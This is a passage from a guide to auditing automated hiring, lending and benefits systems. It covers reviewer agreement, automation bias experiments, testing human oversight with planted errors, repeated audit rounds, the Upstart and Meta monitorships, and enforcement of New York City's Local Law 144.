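They agree on 90 claims, which sounds excellent. But each of them approves 90% of claims, so they would often agree even if they picked their answers at random. Both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would deny 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got beyond that:

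kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.44 here is a poor result because, as the table shows, the reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 claims that at least one of them wanted to deny.

If each reviewer had approved half of the claims and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Kappa can be low just because one answer is rare, so the auditor should publish the whole table along with kappa.

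Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) had pairs of reviewers vote on which documents to include in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of research on AI audits. The reviewers agreed on 82% of the first 50 documents, which could be strong agreement or no better than chance, depending on how many documents each reviewer accepted. They met after every 100 documents to settle conflicts, which is a good habit for case reviewers too.

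If kappa is low after the first 50 files, the reviewers should stop, work out which rule they are reading differently, write down an agreed reading and test it on new files. A high kappa doesn't prove the reviewers are right, because two former caseworkers from the same office may have learned the same mistake.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Some disagreements remain after discussion. Under the rules, a decision may depend on whether a claimant can "reasonably" be expected to work, and two competent people can read the same file and reach different answers. If the auditor forces them to choose one answer, every decision that differs from it will look like an error.

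A useful test of a decision is whether a competent caseworker could have made it on the same evidence. Suppose reviewers find that 255 of 300 sampled decisions pass this test and nine fail, and they can't tell about the other 36. The auditor can then report that between 3% and 15% of the sampled decisions were wrong, and explain what was missing from the 36 files.

The auditor can also compare the system's decisions with the reviewers'. If the reviewers disagree with each other on 20% of cases and the system disagrees with each of them on 22%, it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. A 40% disagreement rate would be much harder to defend. The direction of the disagreements also matters. If nearly all of the 22% are cases that the system would deny and the reviewers would approve, the system is harsher than they are.

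Sometimes the reviewers disagree because the agency has never decided what its rule means. The auditor should report that as a separate fault, since a claimant's benefit may depend on who handles the file, whether or not the agency uses software.

### Whether people catch a system's mistakes

Many organisations rely on a human check to protect people from a faulty system, but reviewers tend to accept the system's output too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias, and recent experiments show that it can do a lot of damage.

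*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Each participant did one round without help and three with recommendations the researchers had designed to look like an AI's. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

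| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often people chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

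People copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. The recommendations swayed even some people who rated them as poor, so asking staff whether they rely on a system isn't enough for an auditor to find out.

The experiment doesn't show that people will accept an obviously bad candidate, because the system never recommended the unqualified one. In any single round, following the recommendation was a harmless way to break a tie, and the discrimination appears only across rounds. The participants also came from an online panel and weren't necessarily recruiters.

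Professionals may not do much better. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Members of the public had earlier done as many sums as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained models to predict the results. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

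A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair model this tendency disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also pushed their choices against Italians. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality, and the professionals' own preferences (Germans for Germans, Italians for Italians) affected their choices about as much with either model as without one.

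Yet the professionals often ignored the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. They still followed enough bad advice to pick up its bias.

The participants in the American experiment followed the system much more closely, perhaps because they had little time and the candidates were nearly equal. Sums and loan games are also very different from real hiring and lending. An auditor therefore has to measure whether a particular team follows its system too much or too little, rather than assume it from either experiment.

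### When people improve the outcome

People seem to help most when they know something relevant that the system doesn't. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes judges who followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time but made no fewer errors about reoffending than judges in a control group. The review also cites research in which some judges did better than the algorithm. When researchers gave a model more information, it got better at predicting those judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others', which suggests the better judges were using facts the algorithm lacked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

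The way people see and correct a recommendation also matters. In some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong label if fixing it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. An agency encourages caseworkers to approve recommendations if it makes them justify every override in writing but lets them approve with one click.

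Training may help, though the evidence is mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were no more likely to accept correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the gap may have another cause. In the résumé experiment, taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so employers can't rely on this effect.

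Showing people the system's bias may also help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts make simulated parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with the chart added.

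Chance could account for nearly all of this improvement, although the researchers ran a simulation in advance and concluded that the different numbers of cases wouldn't distort the results. Participants judged eight cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and small samples produce bigger gaps by chance. Someone who treated everybody alike and was right 60% of the time, roughly the participants' accuracy throughout, would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points.

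### Auditing the staff who approve decisions

An auditor should first check that staff can disagree with the system. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override it and to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this into practical questions for employers, such as whether a recruiter can correct a misread résumé or adjust a ranking, and whether anyone uses recruiters' disagreements to improve the system.

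Override rates are easy to calculate from the logs but hard to interpret. If caseworkers override 2% of recommendations, they may be approving the rest without reading them, or the system may be very good. The auditor has to find out whether the overrides were right.

Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and caseworkers override 50. Blind review shows that 20 of the overrides corrected a mistake and 30 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The caseworkers missed the other 80 mistakes and added 30 of their own, so 110 decisions were wrong, 10 more than there would have been without the human check. Reviewers could estimate this by reading the 50 overrides and a random 300 of the other 950 files, where they would expect to find about 25 mistakes.

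The auditor should also break down overrides by group and by whether they were harsher or more lenient than the recommendation, because overrides can turn a fair recommendation into an unfair decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and that they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

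The time spent on each case can show that a check was too quick to be real, such as 40 seconds on a 12-page medical file. The logs are a crude measure, though, because a caseworker may leave a file open over lunch or handle an easy claim quickly and well. The auditor should also look at the workload. A caseworker who must finish 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, and the manager who set that target is responsible for the time limit.

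**Planted errors** are the most direct test. The auditor makes up realistic claims with clearly wrong recommendations and has two experts confirm the errors. The agency then slips the claims into the normal queue and removes them before anyone sends a letter or a payment. The auditor also needs to plant some claims with correct recommendations, or a caseworker who rejects every recommendation would get a perfect score.

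Caseworkers who catch 14 of 40 clearly wrong recommendations and override four of 40 correct ones have a catch rate of 35% and a false override rate of 10%. With only 40 errors in the test, the true catch rate could be from about 21% to 52%. That range is narrow enough to judge the check as a whole but far too wide to judge one caseworker, so the auditor should report results for the team. The agency should tell staff that tests will happen but not when. It should also keep planted errors rare, because people who see a mistake every hour will look harder than they normally do.

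Planted errors work only for mistakes that somebody could notice in one file, not for a bias that appears only across hundreds of files.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on people catching a system's errors, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't reliably do this. In London, for example, police officers judged three times as many matches from a live face recognition system to be correct as actually were.

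Green also argues that an ineffective check can be worse than none. Officials who distrust an algorithm may approve it anyway because a person will make the final decision, and they can blame that person if something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had investigated badly, but they hadn't chosen to use the system.

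Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. If an agency thinks an algorithm needs frequent correction, Green says it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to publish its reasons and experimental evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm, and get public approval. It should then keep monitoring how staff use it.

### Replies to Green

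One reply is that people often fail because they work in poor conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four requirements, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies to the design of oversight jobs. The overseer must have the power to change what happens, know enough about the system and the case, be able to pay attention and act independently, and want the oversight to work. A caseworker with four minutes a file and no access to the medical evidence fails at least two of these requirements. The requirements are a useful checklist for an auditor, but they only partly answer Green, who accepts that better design could help but doubts that it could help enough. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, especially if the agency bought the algorithm because it predicts better than its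 staff do.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reply that the person approving each decision shouldn't be the only overseer. In their scheme, some people correct single outputs, others watch results over days or weeks and can retrain the system, and others enforce the law. They would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This would deal with the résumé problem, since someone looking at all the rounds together could see the bias. Green criticises only judgement at the moment of decision, so the two positions are closer than they look. Gaube and colleagues also concede that oversight can become symbolic, that relying on AI can erode the skills people need to check it, and that oversight is difficult to test.

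Another defence of human oversight is that it has value even when it doesn't reduce errors. *Better Together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside freedom from discrimination. A claimant may reasonably want to explain an illness to a person who can respond and is accountable for the decision. That is a good reason to keep a caseworker involved, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the caseworker will catch the system's mistakes.

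Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. Suppose the agency has assured the legislature that a caseworker checks every denial, but its caseworkers catch only 14 of the 40 planted errors. The auditor should report that the check probably misses about half to four fifths of clear errors, and describe the time, information and authority the caseworkers had. Until the agency improves those conditions and repeats the test, it shouldn't use the human check as a reason to tolerate the system's errors.

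## Running the second and later rounds

If the benefits agency gives its caseworkers more time and they then catch 24 of 40 planted errors instead of 14, the extra time may have helped, or the second set of errors may have been easier to spot. The auditor can rule out the second explanation only by making both tests equally hard, which means planning for the second round during the first.

### Making rounds comparable

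The auditor should use the same questions, groups and formulas as in the first round. For each round, the auditor should keep a file recording the model version, the settings, the cut-off, the period covered, and how staff extracted the data.

A change in audit method can make it look as if the system has changed. In an earlier example, errors in estimating race made a 20-point gap in approval rates look like 12 points. If the lender then began asking applicants for their race, the measured gap would rise to 20 points even though the lender's decisions had not changed. An auditor who adopts a better method should calculate at least one round with both the old and new methods and publish both results.

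Rerunning old cases helps separate the effect of a change in the system from the effect of a change in the applicants. Suppose a résumé scorer recommended 45% of women last year and 36% this year, and the vendor updated the model in between. The auditor runs last year's applications through the new version, which recommends 43% of the women. By this measure, the update accounts for two points of the nine-point drop and the change in applicants accounts for seven.

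If the vendor has kept the old version, the auditor can also run this year's applications through it. Suppose it recommends 40% of the women. By this comparison, the change in applicants accounts for five points and the update for four. The two comparisons give different answers because the update lowers the rate for women more among this year's applicants than among last year's, so the auditor should report both results.

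Rerunning old cases also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version recommended 500 of 1,000 past applicants and the new one recommends 470 of the same people. If these were two separate samples, z would be only 1.3. But the auditor can see that 50 people lost a recommendation and 20 gained one. If the update had no overall tendency, those 70 changes would split about evenly. Testing against an even split gives a z of (50 − 20)/√70, or 3.6.

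A language model may give different answers for the same file, so the auditor should run the old version twice to see how many results change without any change to the system. The auditor still needs a fresh sample, because last year's files can't show how the system handles a new kind of applicant.

Auditors also need to rerun the tests that found faults the organisation says it has fixed. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* recommends saving the whole test, including its purpose, the exact inputs and the basis for judging the result, so that another auditor can repeat it after the fix.

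### False alarms in repeated tests

An auditor who tests every month will get more false alarms than one who tests once a year. Suppose a system treats men and women alike, and the auditor tests each month's new applicants at the usual 5% significance level. The chance of at least one false alarm in 12 independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With four independent comparisons a month, it rises to 91%.

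The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 12 tests, each result must have a probability below about 0.4%, which means a z of at least 2.87 instead of 1.96. The chance of any false alarm during the year is then just under 5%.

The correction makes real problems harder to detect. If a tool assesses 200 men and 200 women a month, and its underlying recommendation rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, the chance of detecting the gap in a given month falls from about 52% to 20%. A sensible compromise is to treat a z between 1.96 and 2.87 as a reason to read some files, and a z above 2.87 as a finding.

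### A test for continuous checking

The Bonferroni correction works only if the auditor knows in advance how many tests there will be. A sequential test is better for a dashboard that staff check every day, because it remains valid however often they look. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the system is fair.

1. The auditor pairs each man who applies with the next woman, and ignores the pairs in which the tool recommends both people or neither.
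2. In each remaining pair, the tool has recommended one person. If the selection rates are equal, that person is as likely to be the woman as the man.
3. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets 20% of the current total on the man each time. The total grows by a fifth if the tool recommended him and shrinks by a fifth if it recommended her.
4. The auditor raises an alarm if the total ever reaches $20.

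If the tool treats men and women alike, these are fair bets, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every pair for years with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

If the true rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, half the pairs count and the man wins 60% of those. The total grows by about 2% per counted pair and typically reaches $20 after about 300 men and 300 women have applied. To look for gaps in either direction, the auditor can split the dollar into two accounts, bet one on men and the other on women, and raise an alarm when they add up to $20.

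If the true rates were 50% and 48%, someone who always bet 20% would slowly lose money, because that bet is too large for such a small gap. More advanced versions adjust the bet as results come in. An alarm doesn't show how large the gap is, so the auditor still has to measure it.

### When there are too few people

Many deployers assess too few people to detect a modest change between rounds. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of people needed in each period is approximately:

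n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the group's selection rates in the two periods. For a fall from 50% to 45%, n is 7.84 × 0.4975/0.0025, or about 1,560. An employer with 200 female applicants a year would need almost eight years of data for each period. With 200 women in each period, the fall would have to be much larger, from 50% to about 36%, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

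If the rate for 200 women falls from 50% to 45%, the 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of 5. A small employer should report that range instead of "no change". Rerunning old files will usually be more informative than waiting for enough new applicants.

### Three years of reports on Upstart

The US lending platform Upstart uses a model to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early, using unconventional information such as where they studied. In 2020 two campaign groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that the education data could lead to discrimination. Upstart disputed the centre's findings but agreed to independent testing. The law firm Relman Colfax became the monitor under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Working with two other firms, it issued four public reports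 between April 2021 and March 2024.

The monitor compared approval rates using the impact ratio, with white applicants as the comparison group for race. If a ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant, the monitor looked for a fairer model. According to the third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. Upstart supplied the 2022 result because the monitor chose to spend its time on other analyses. The report doesn't give exact ratios when it describes these results, so it doesn't show whether the gap grew or shrank.

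The monitor also checked whether any single input was acting mainly as a stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age, and found no good evidence of this. It then tried many combinations of inputs and settings, and found a model that would probably have met Upstart's needs while reducing the gap for Black applicants. But Upstart had updated its own model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended a procedure that Upstart could apply to each new version.

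Upstart took most of this advice. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, says Upstart improved the tests it runs before every model update and adopted the 0.90 threshold. Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores before the monitoring began.

The monitor and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart should give up for a fairer model. Suppose the current model has an accuracy score of 80, with an uncertainty range of 78 to 82, and a fairer model scores 79. The monitor would presume that the fairer model was good enough, because 79 is within that range. Upstart preferred to measure the difference between the two models directly. It might find that the fairer one was 0.7 to 1.3 points worse, and reject it.

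Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, for the same reason that rerunning old cases is more sensitive than comparing separate samples. But it doesn't show whether a one-point loss matters. The monitor pointed out that some lenders accept a 5% drop in performance before they rebuild a model, and warned that testing could become "window-dressing" if a fairer model had to be exactly as accurate. Upstart replied that its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

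The monitoring ended without agreement on an acceptable loss of accuracy. Upstart proposed a special programme offering lower interest rates to disadvantaged groups, but the monitor and the campaign groups declined to collaborate on it. It would have been better to agree on a limit before the first round, when nobody knew which models it would rule out.

### The reviews of Meta's housing advertisements

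In June 2022 Meta settled a US government lawsuit alleging that its system for delivering housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. According to the US Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty and built a new system to reduce the disparities. Reviews of the new system are a rare public example of auditors applying the same formula several times, though it isn't a hiring or lending system.

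The formula compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who were eligible to see it. If men account for 50% of the eligible audience's recent ad views but only 40% of the views of a particular advertisement, its "variance" is 10%. The settlement set one target for the share of housing advertisements with a variance of 10% or less, and another for the share with a variance of 5% or less.

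Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the government approved it. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it had passed the first review, and it also passed the next four. The table shows the results by estimated race for advertisements with at least 300 views, from Guidehouse's review of late 2023 and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

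| Variance by race | Target share of advertisements | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| 5% or less | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

The formula and these targets were the same in both periods, so the improvement is easy to see, but it's harder to know whether the underlying figures were right. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement and got exactly the same answers. It also tested parts of Meta's process on artificial data it created and found that the results were sensitive to the rule for estimating race, though it considered Meta's rule reasonable. But it had no individual records from the period under review.

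Outside researchers tested the system without Meta's help. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought 36 pairs of advertisements for products such as hair care, golf and college courses. They labelled one in each pair as housing, which switched the new system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

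This is good evidence that the system did what the settlement required. However, advertisements with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. In four of six tests, the hair-care advertisement reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. The researchers also tried dividing the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so the loss was avoidable.

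Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which had no agreed targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-care advertisement as one of these, 55–60% of the people who saw it were Black, compared with 43–44% with the housing label and 60–65% with the system off. The test used only one advertisement, repeated with three audiences, but it suggests that the system changed who saw the advertisement much less where no reviewer was checking.

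Court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the latest from October 2024 with an update that December.

### How fixed tests and routine weaken an audit

A company that knows the formula in advance can meet the target without helping the people the target is meant to protect. Under Meta's settlement, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced by sex, because the formula counts views instead of people.

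The target also gave the smallest advertisements the same weight as the largest. Only 81% of advertisements with more than 1,000 views had to meet the 10% limit for race, so Meta could have let the other 19% exceed it. Using public data on 2024 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues estimated that if a platform exempted the largest 19%, the limit would not cover 79% of all views. They don't claim that Meta did this.

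The problem is much older than AI. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner in official emissions tests than on the road. A vendor could adjust its résumé scorer to do well on the 500 applications an auditor reruns every year. The vendor might not intend to cheat, since engineers naturally work on whatever the last report criticised.

The auditor should keep a fixed set of tests for comparison and add new ones the organisation hasn't seen. For example, the auditor could run 500 old applications and 500 new ones. If the system improves on the old set but not on the new one, the vendor has probably tuned it to the test. It also helps to check something the target leaves out, such as how many different people see an advertisement.

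Auditors can also become careless. After four clean rounds, they may rerun last year's script, see a familiar figure and sign the report. Suppose the vendor has changed its scoring scale from 0 to 100 to 0 to 1,000, but the script still counts everyone above 60 as recommended. Almost everybody will pass, so the impact ratio will be close to 1. Even experienced auditors can miss the error if they expect good news. The factory inspectors mentioned earlier were more lenient at sites they had visited before.

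As an easy safeguard, someone new to the audit can recalculate one main result from the raw data without seeing last year's answer. A colleague can also plant a few faults in a copy of the data, such as duplicate applicants or a missing month, and see whether the audit team notices.

### What later rounds cost

A second round should take less time than the first, because the team already has its scripts and understands the data. The sample benefits audit described earlier took 60 working days. If later rounds took 40 days each, three yearly audits would need 140 days instead of 180. The agency should still pay for new interviews each time, since people who claimed last year can't describe problems that claimants are having now.

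Outside testing can be cheap when the auditor doesn't need the company's permission. Imana and colleagues spent up to $20 on each advertisement, so the 36 pairs they ran cost at most $1,440, not counting the researchers' time. In the Upstart monitoring, by contrast, confidentiality safeguards made testing much slower and more laborious than it would have been inside the company or in a confidential review by a regulator. An organisation that expects several rounds should set up secure access once and keep it.

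Some parts of an audit also need repeating more often than others. Gomez and colleagues judge that tests of a model's behaviour cost the most and go out of date fastest, while governance reviews cost less and stay valid longer. A hospital that updates its sepsis model twice a year but rarely changes who is responsible for it would probably need to repeat the behaviour tests more often than the governance review.

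Software can only partly make up for a shortage of staff. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools up to 2023. Many helped auditors evaluate a system or manage standards, but far fewer helped them discover harms, communicate results or press for changes. Auditors often adapted existing tools or built their own, so the budget for later rounds should fund someone to maintain these tools.

### What AI tools can take over

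AI tools can already help auditors by suggesting tests, flagging possible failures and drafting reports. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (September 2026) had 71 students try to find failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe product advice. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI tools that did these three tasks.

With the tools, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% of attempts. They also tried a wider range of approaches, although some said the suggestions limited their own ideas. The students decided which of their attempts had succeeded, and no independent expert checked, so the tools may have changed their standards as well as their skill. Half or more of the improvement could in principle be an illusion. Thirty-five of the 71 students found no failures with or without the tools.

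The students relied heavily on the tools' judgement. The software flagged a possible failure in 275 of 310 attempts, and the student recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those. But the students counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful, so somebody still had to decide which flags mattered. The students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged, and one admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports.

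All this concerns generative AI, which produces text that a person can judge by reading it. A hiring or benefits system produces scores and decisions, and an auditor often can't tell whether one is wrong without comparing many cases or learning what happened later. The participants were also students, not professional auditors. The tools ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning switched off. Newer models would probably flag failures more accurately, but their better drafts might make people even less inclined to check them.

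In an audit of a decision system, AI could reasonably write the analysis scripts, sort complaints, match old column names to new ones and suggest test cases. An auditor should run the scripts on a small file with known answers, compare each serious finding with the original records, and read a random sample of the complaints that the AI set aside. People should still choose the standard, interview those affected and decide what the evidence supports.

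Four industry practitioners who reviewed the students' results also wanted to evaluate the AI tools themselves. One reason is that an updated tool can make two rounds impossible to compare. Suppose a benefits system makes 100 serious errors a year, and the auditor's software finds 80 of them in the first year and 96 in the second because the software has improved. The benefits system would seem 20% worse even though it hadn't changed. The auditor can catch this by running both versions of the software on the same set of old files before starting the new round.

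## Getting findings published, enforced and acted on

A second audit may show that last year's fault is still there. The auditor usually can't fix it, so someone with power over the system has to read the report, understand it and have a reason to act.

### What a usable report contains

A manager should be able to tell from the report what to change first, and another auditor should be able to repeat the work. That requires at least:

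- The scope, meaning which decisions and people the auditor examined and which the auditor left out.
- The system's version, settings and cut-off, with the dates when each applied.
- The data, including who extracted it and how much is missing for each group.
- The method, with formulas and scripts.
- The limits, including any request the organisation refused and the conditions under which the findings hold.
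- The findings, in order of severity.
- For each finding, the person who must fix it, a deadline, and a date for retesting.

The table shows how the last two items might look for the benefits agency's fraud system, in a report dated September 1.

| Finding | Severity | Owner | Action and deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 100 test claims got a flag only in Spanish, and two only in English | High | Head of claims, who can switch the system off | Stop flagging Spanish claims now; get a corrected version from the vendor by November 1 | November 15, with the old claims and 100 new ones |
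| 30% of flags were correct, although the agency had promised at least half | High | Agency director | Correct the statement to the legislature by September 15; raise the cut-off by October 1 | March 1, on flags that investigators have closed since the change |
| 54 of 60 flags for a single large deposit were needless | Medium | Head of fraud policy | Keep or drop the rule, and publish the reasons, by October 15 | March 1 |

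Severity should depend on how many people a fault affects, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the harm. A fault that leaves three deaf claimants without their income is more serious than one that delays 500 letters by a day. The cost of the repair shouldn't affect the rating, or serious faults that are expensive to fix will tend to be rated "medium".

Each finding should have one owner with enough authority to make the change. If only the vendor can repair the software, the deployer still needs an owner who can stop using it. Only the auditor should be able to mark the finding as fixed, after the retest.

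The organisation should also have to answer each finding in writing. Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a large platform whose audit result isn't fully positive has one month to set out what it will do, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. Any audit contract could include the same rule.

### Full publication, summaries and confidential reports

Publishing an audit's findings in full lets outsiders check the work and rejected applicants see how a tool treated people like them. It can also help fraudsters avoid detection, expose members of small groups, or give lawyers evidence against the organisation.

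The legal risk gives companies a reason not to look for faults. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, cites economic research suggesting that firms publish results about themselves only when keeping quiet would hurt them more. No federal agency has promised to protect employers for audits they publish under the city's law, so an employer that posts a low impact ratio may face a discrimination claim that a less open competitor avoids.

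A summary is quicker to read and reveals fewer secrets, but whoever writes it can leave out the worst results. A vendor could truthfully publish one overall impact ratio of 0.90 and omit 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. A company may give the auditor more access if the report is confidential, but outsiders then have to trust both the auditor and the company.

For most decision systems, it works best to give the regulator the full report and to publish the method, the limits, the results for every group and the status of each finding, in the auditor's own words. Code, personal records and the exact rules for detecting fraud can stay private. If people could exploit a fault before the organisation fixes it, the auditor can delay publishing that finding for a fixed period, such as 60 days. Old reports should stay online so that readers can see whether a fault keeps coming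 back.

### Searching for New York's audits

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of their audit results, but nobody has to tell the city where it is. Five months after enforcement began, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

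These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use an automated tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. It might also have sent the notice by email, hidden the report on an obscure page, or done the audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider sees no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the law applied.

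The share of employers that complied with the duty to publish could be anywhere from 5%, if all 391 used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only the 18 that published did. People outside the companies can't narrow that range much.

The employer decides for itself whether it relies on the tool enough for the law to apply, and an applicant can't see how much weight the employer gives a score. The vendor often knows more about the tool than the employer does, but the law puts the duty on the employer.

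Employers also have little financial reason to comply. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year. Even at that maximum, an employer would save money on average by skipping a $20,000 audit unless its chance of being caught was above about 4%.

Nearly all the reports that the students found had impact ratios above 0.8. The researchers suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether the law applied may help explain this. That is plausible, but just over half of the audits in the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues included a ratio below 0.8. Either later publishers were less selective or the two teams counted differently.

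The city could remove most of the uncertainty by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a one-page form each year. Employers would list their hiring software and, for each tool, either link to the audit or explain why the law doesn't apply. Some would still give false answers, but the city could check them.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In a report published on December 2, 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined how the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site.

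The low number is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. DLA Piper reports that state auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's complaints page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that skip the audit, the summary or the notices, but an applicant who never got a notice may not know there is anything to report.

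The Comptroller's office also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, but the office found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The fullest account is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consulting firm that sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

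The 17 were potential violations, and several may have come from one company. But all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the department had missed these problems among the companies that were easiest to check. Its review also couldn't detect an employer that had published nothing.

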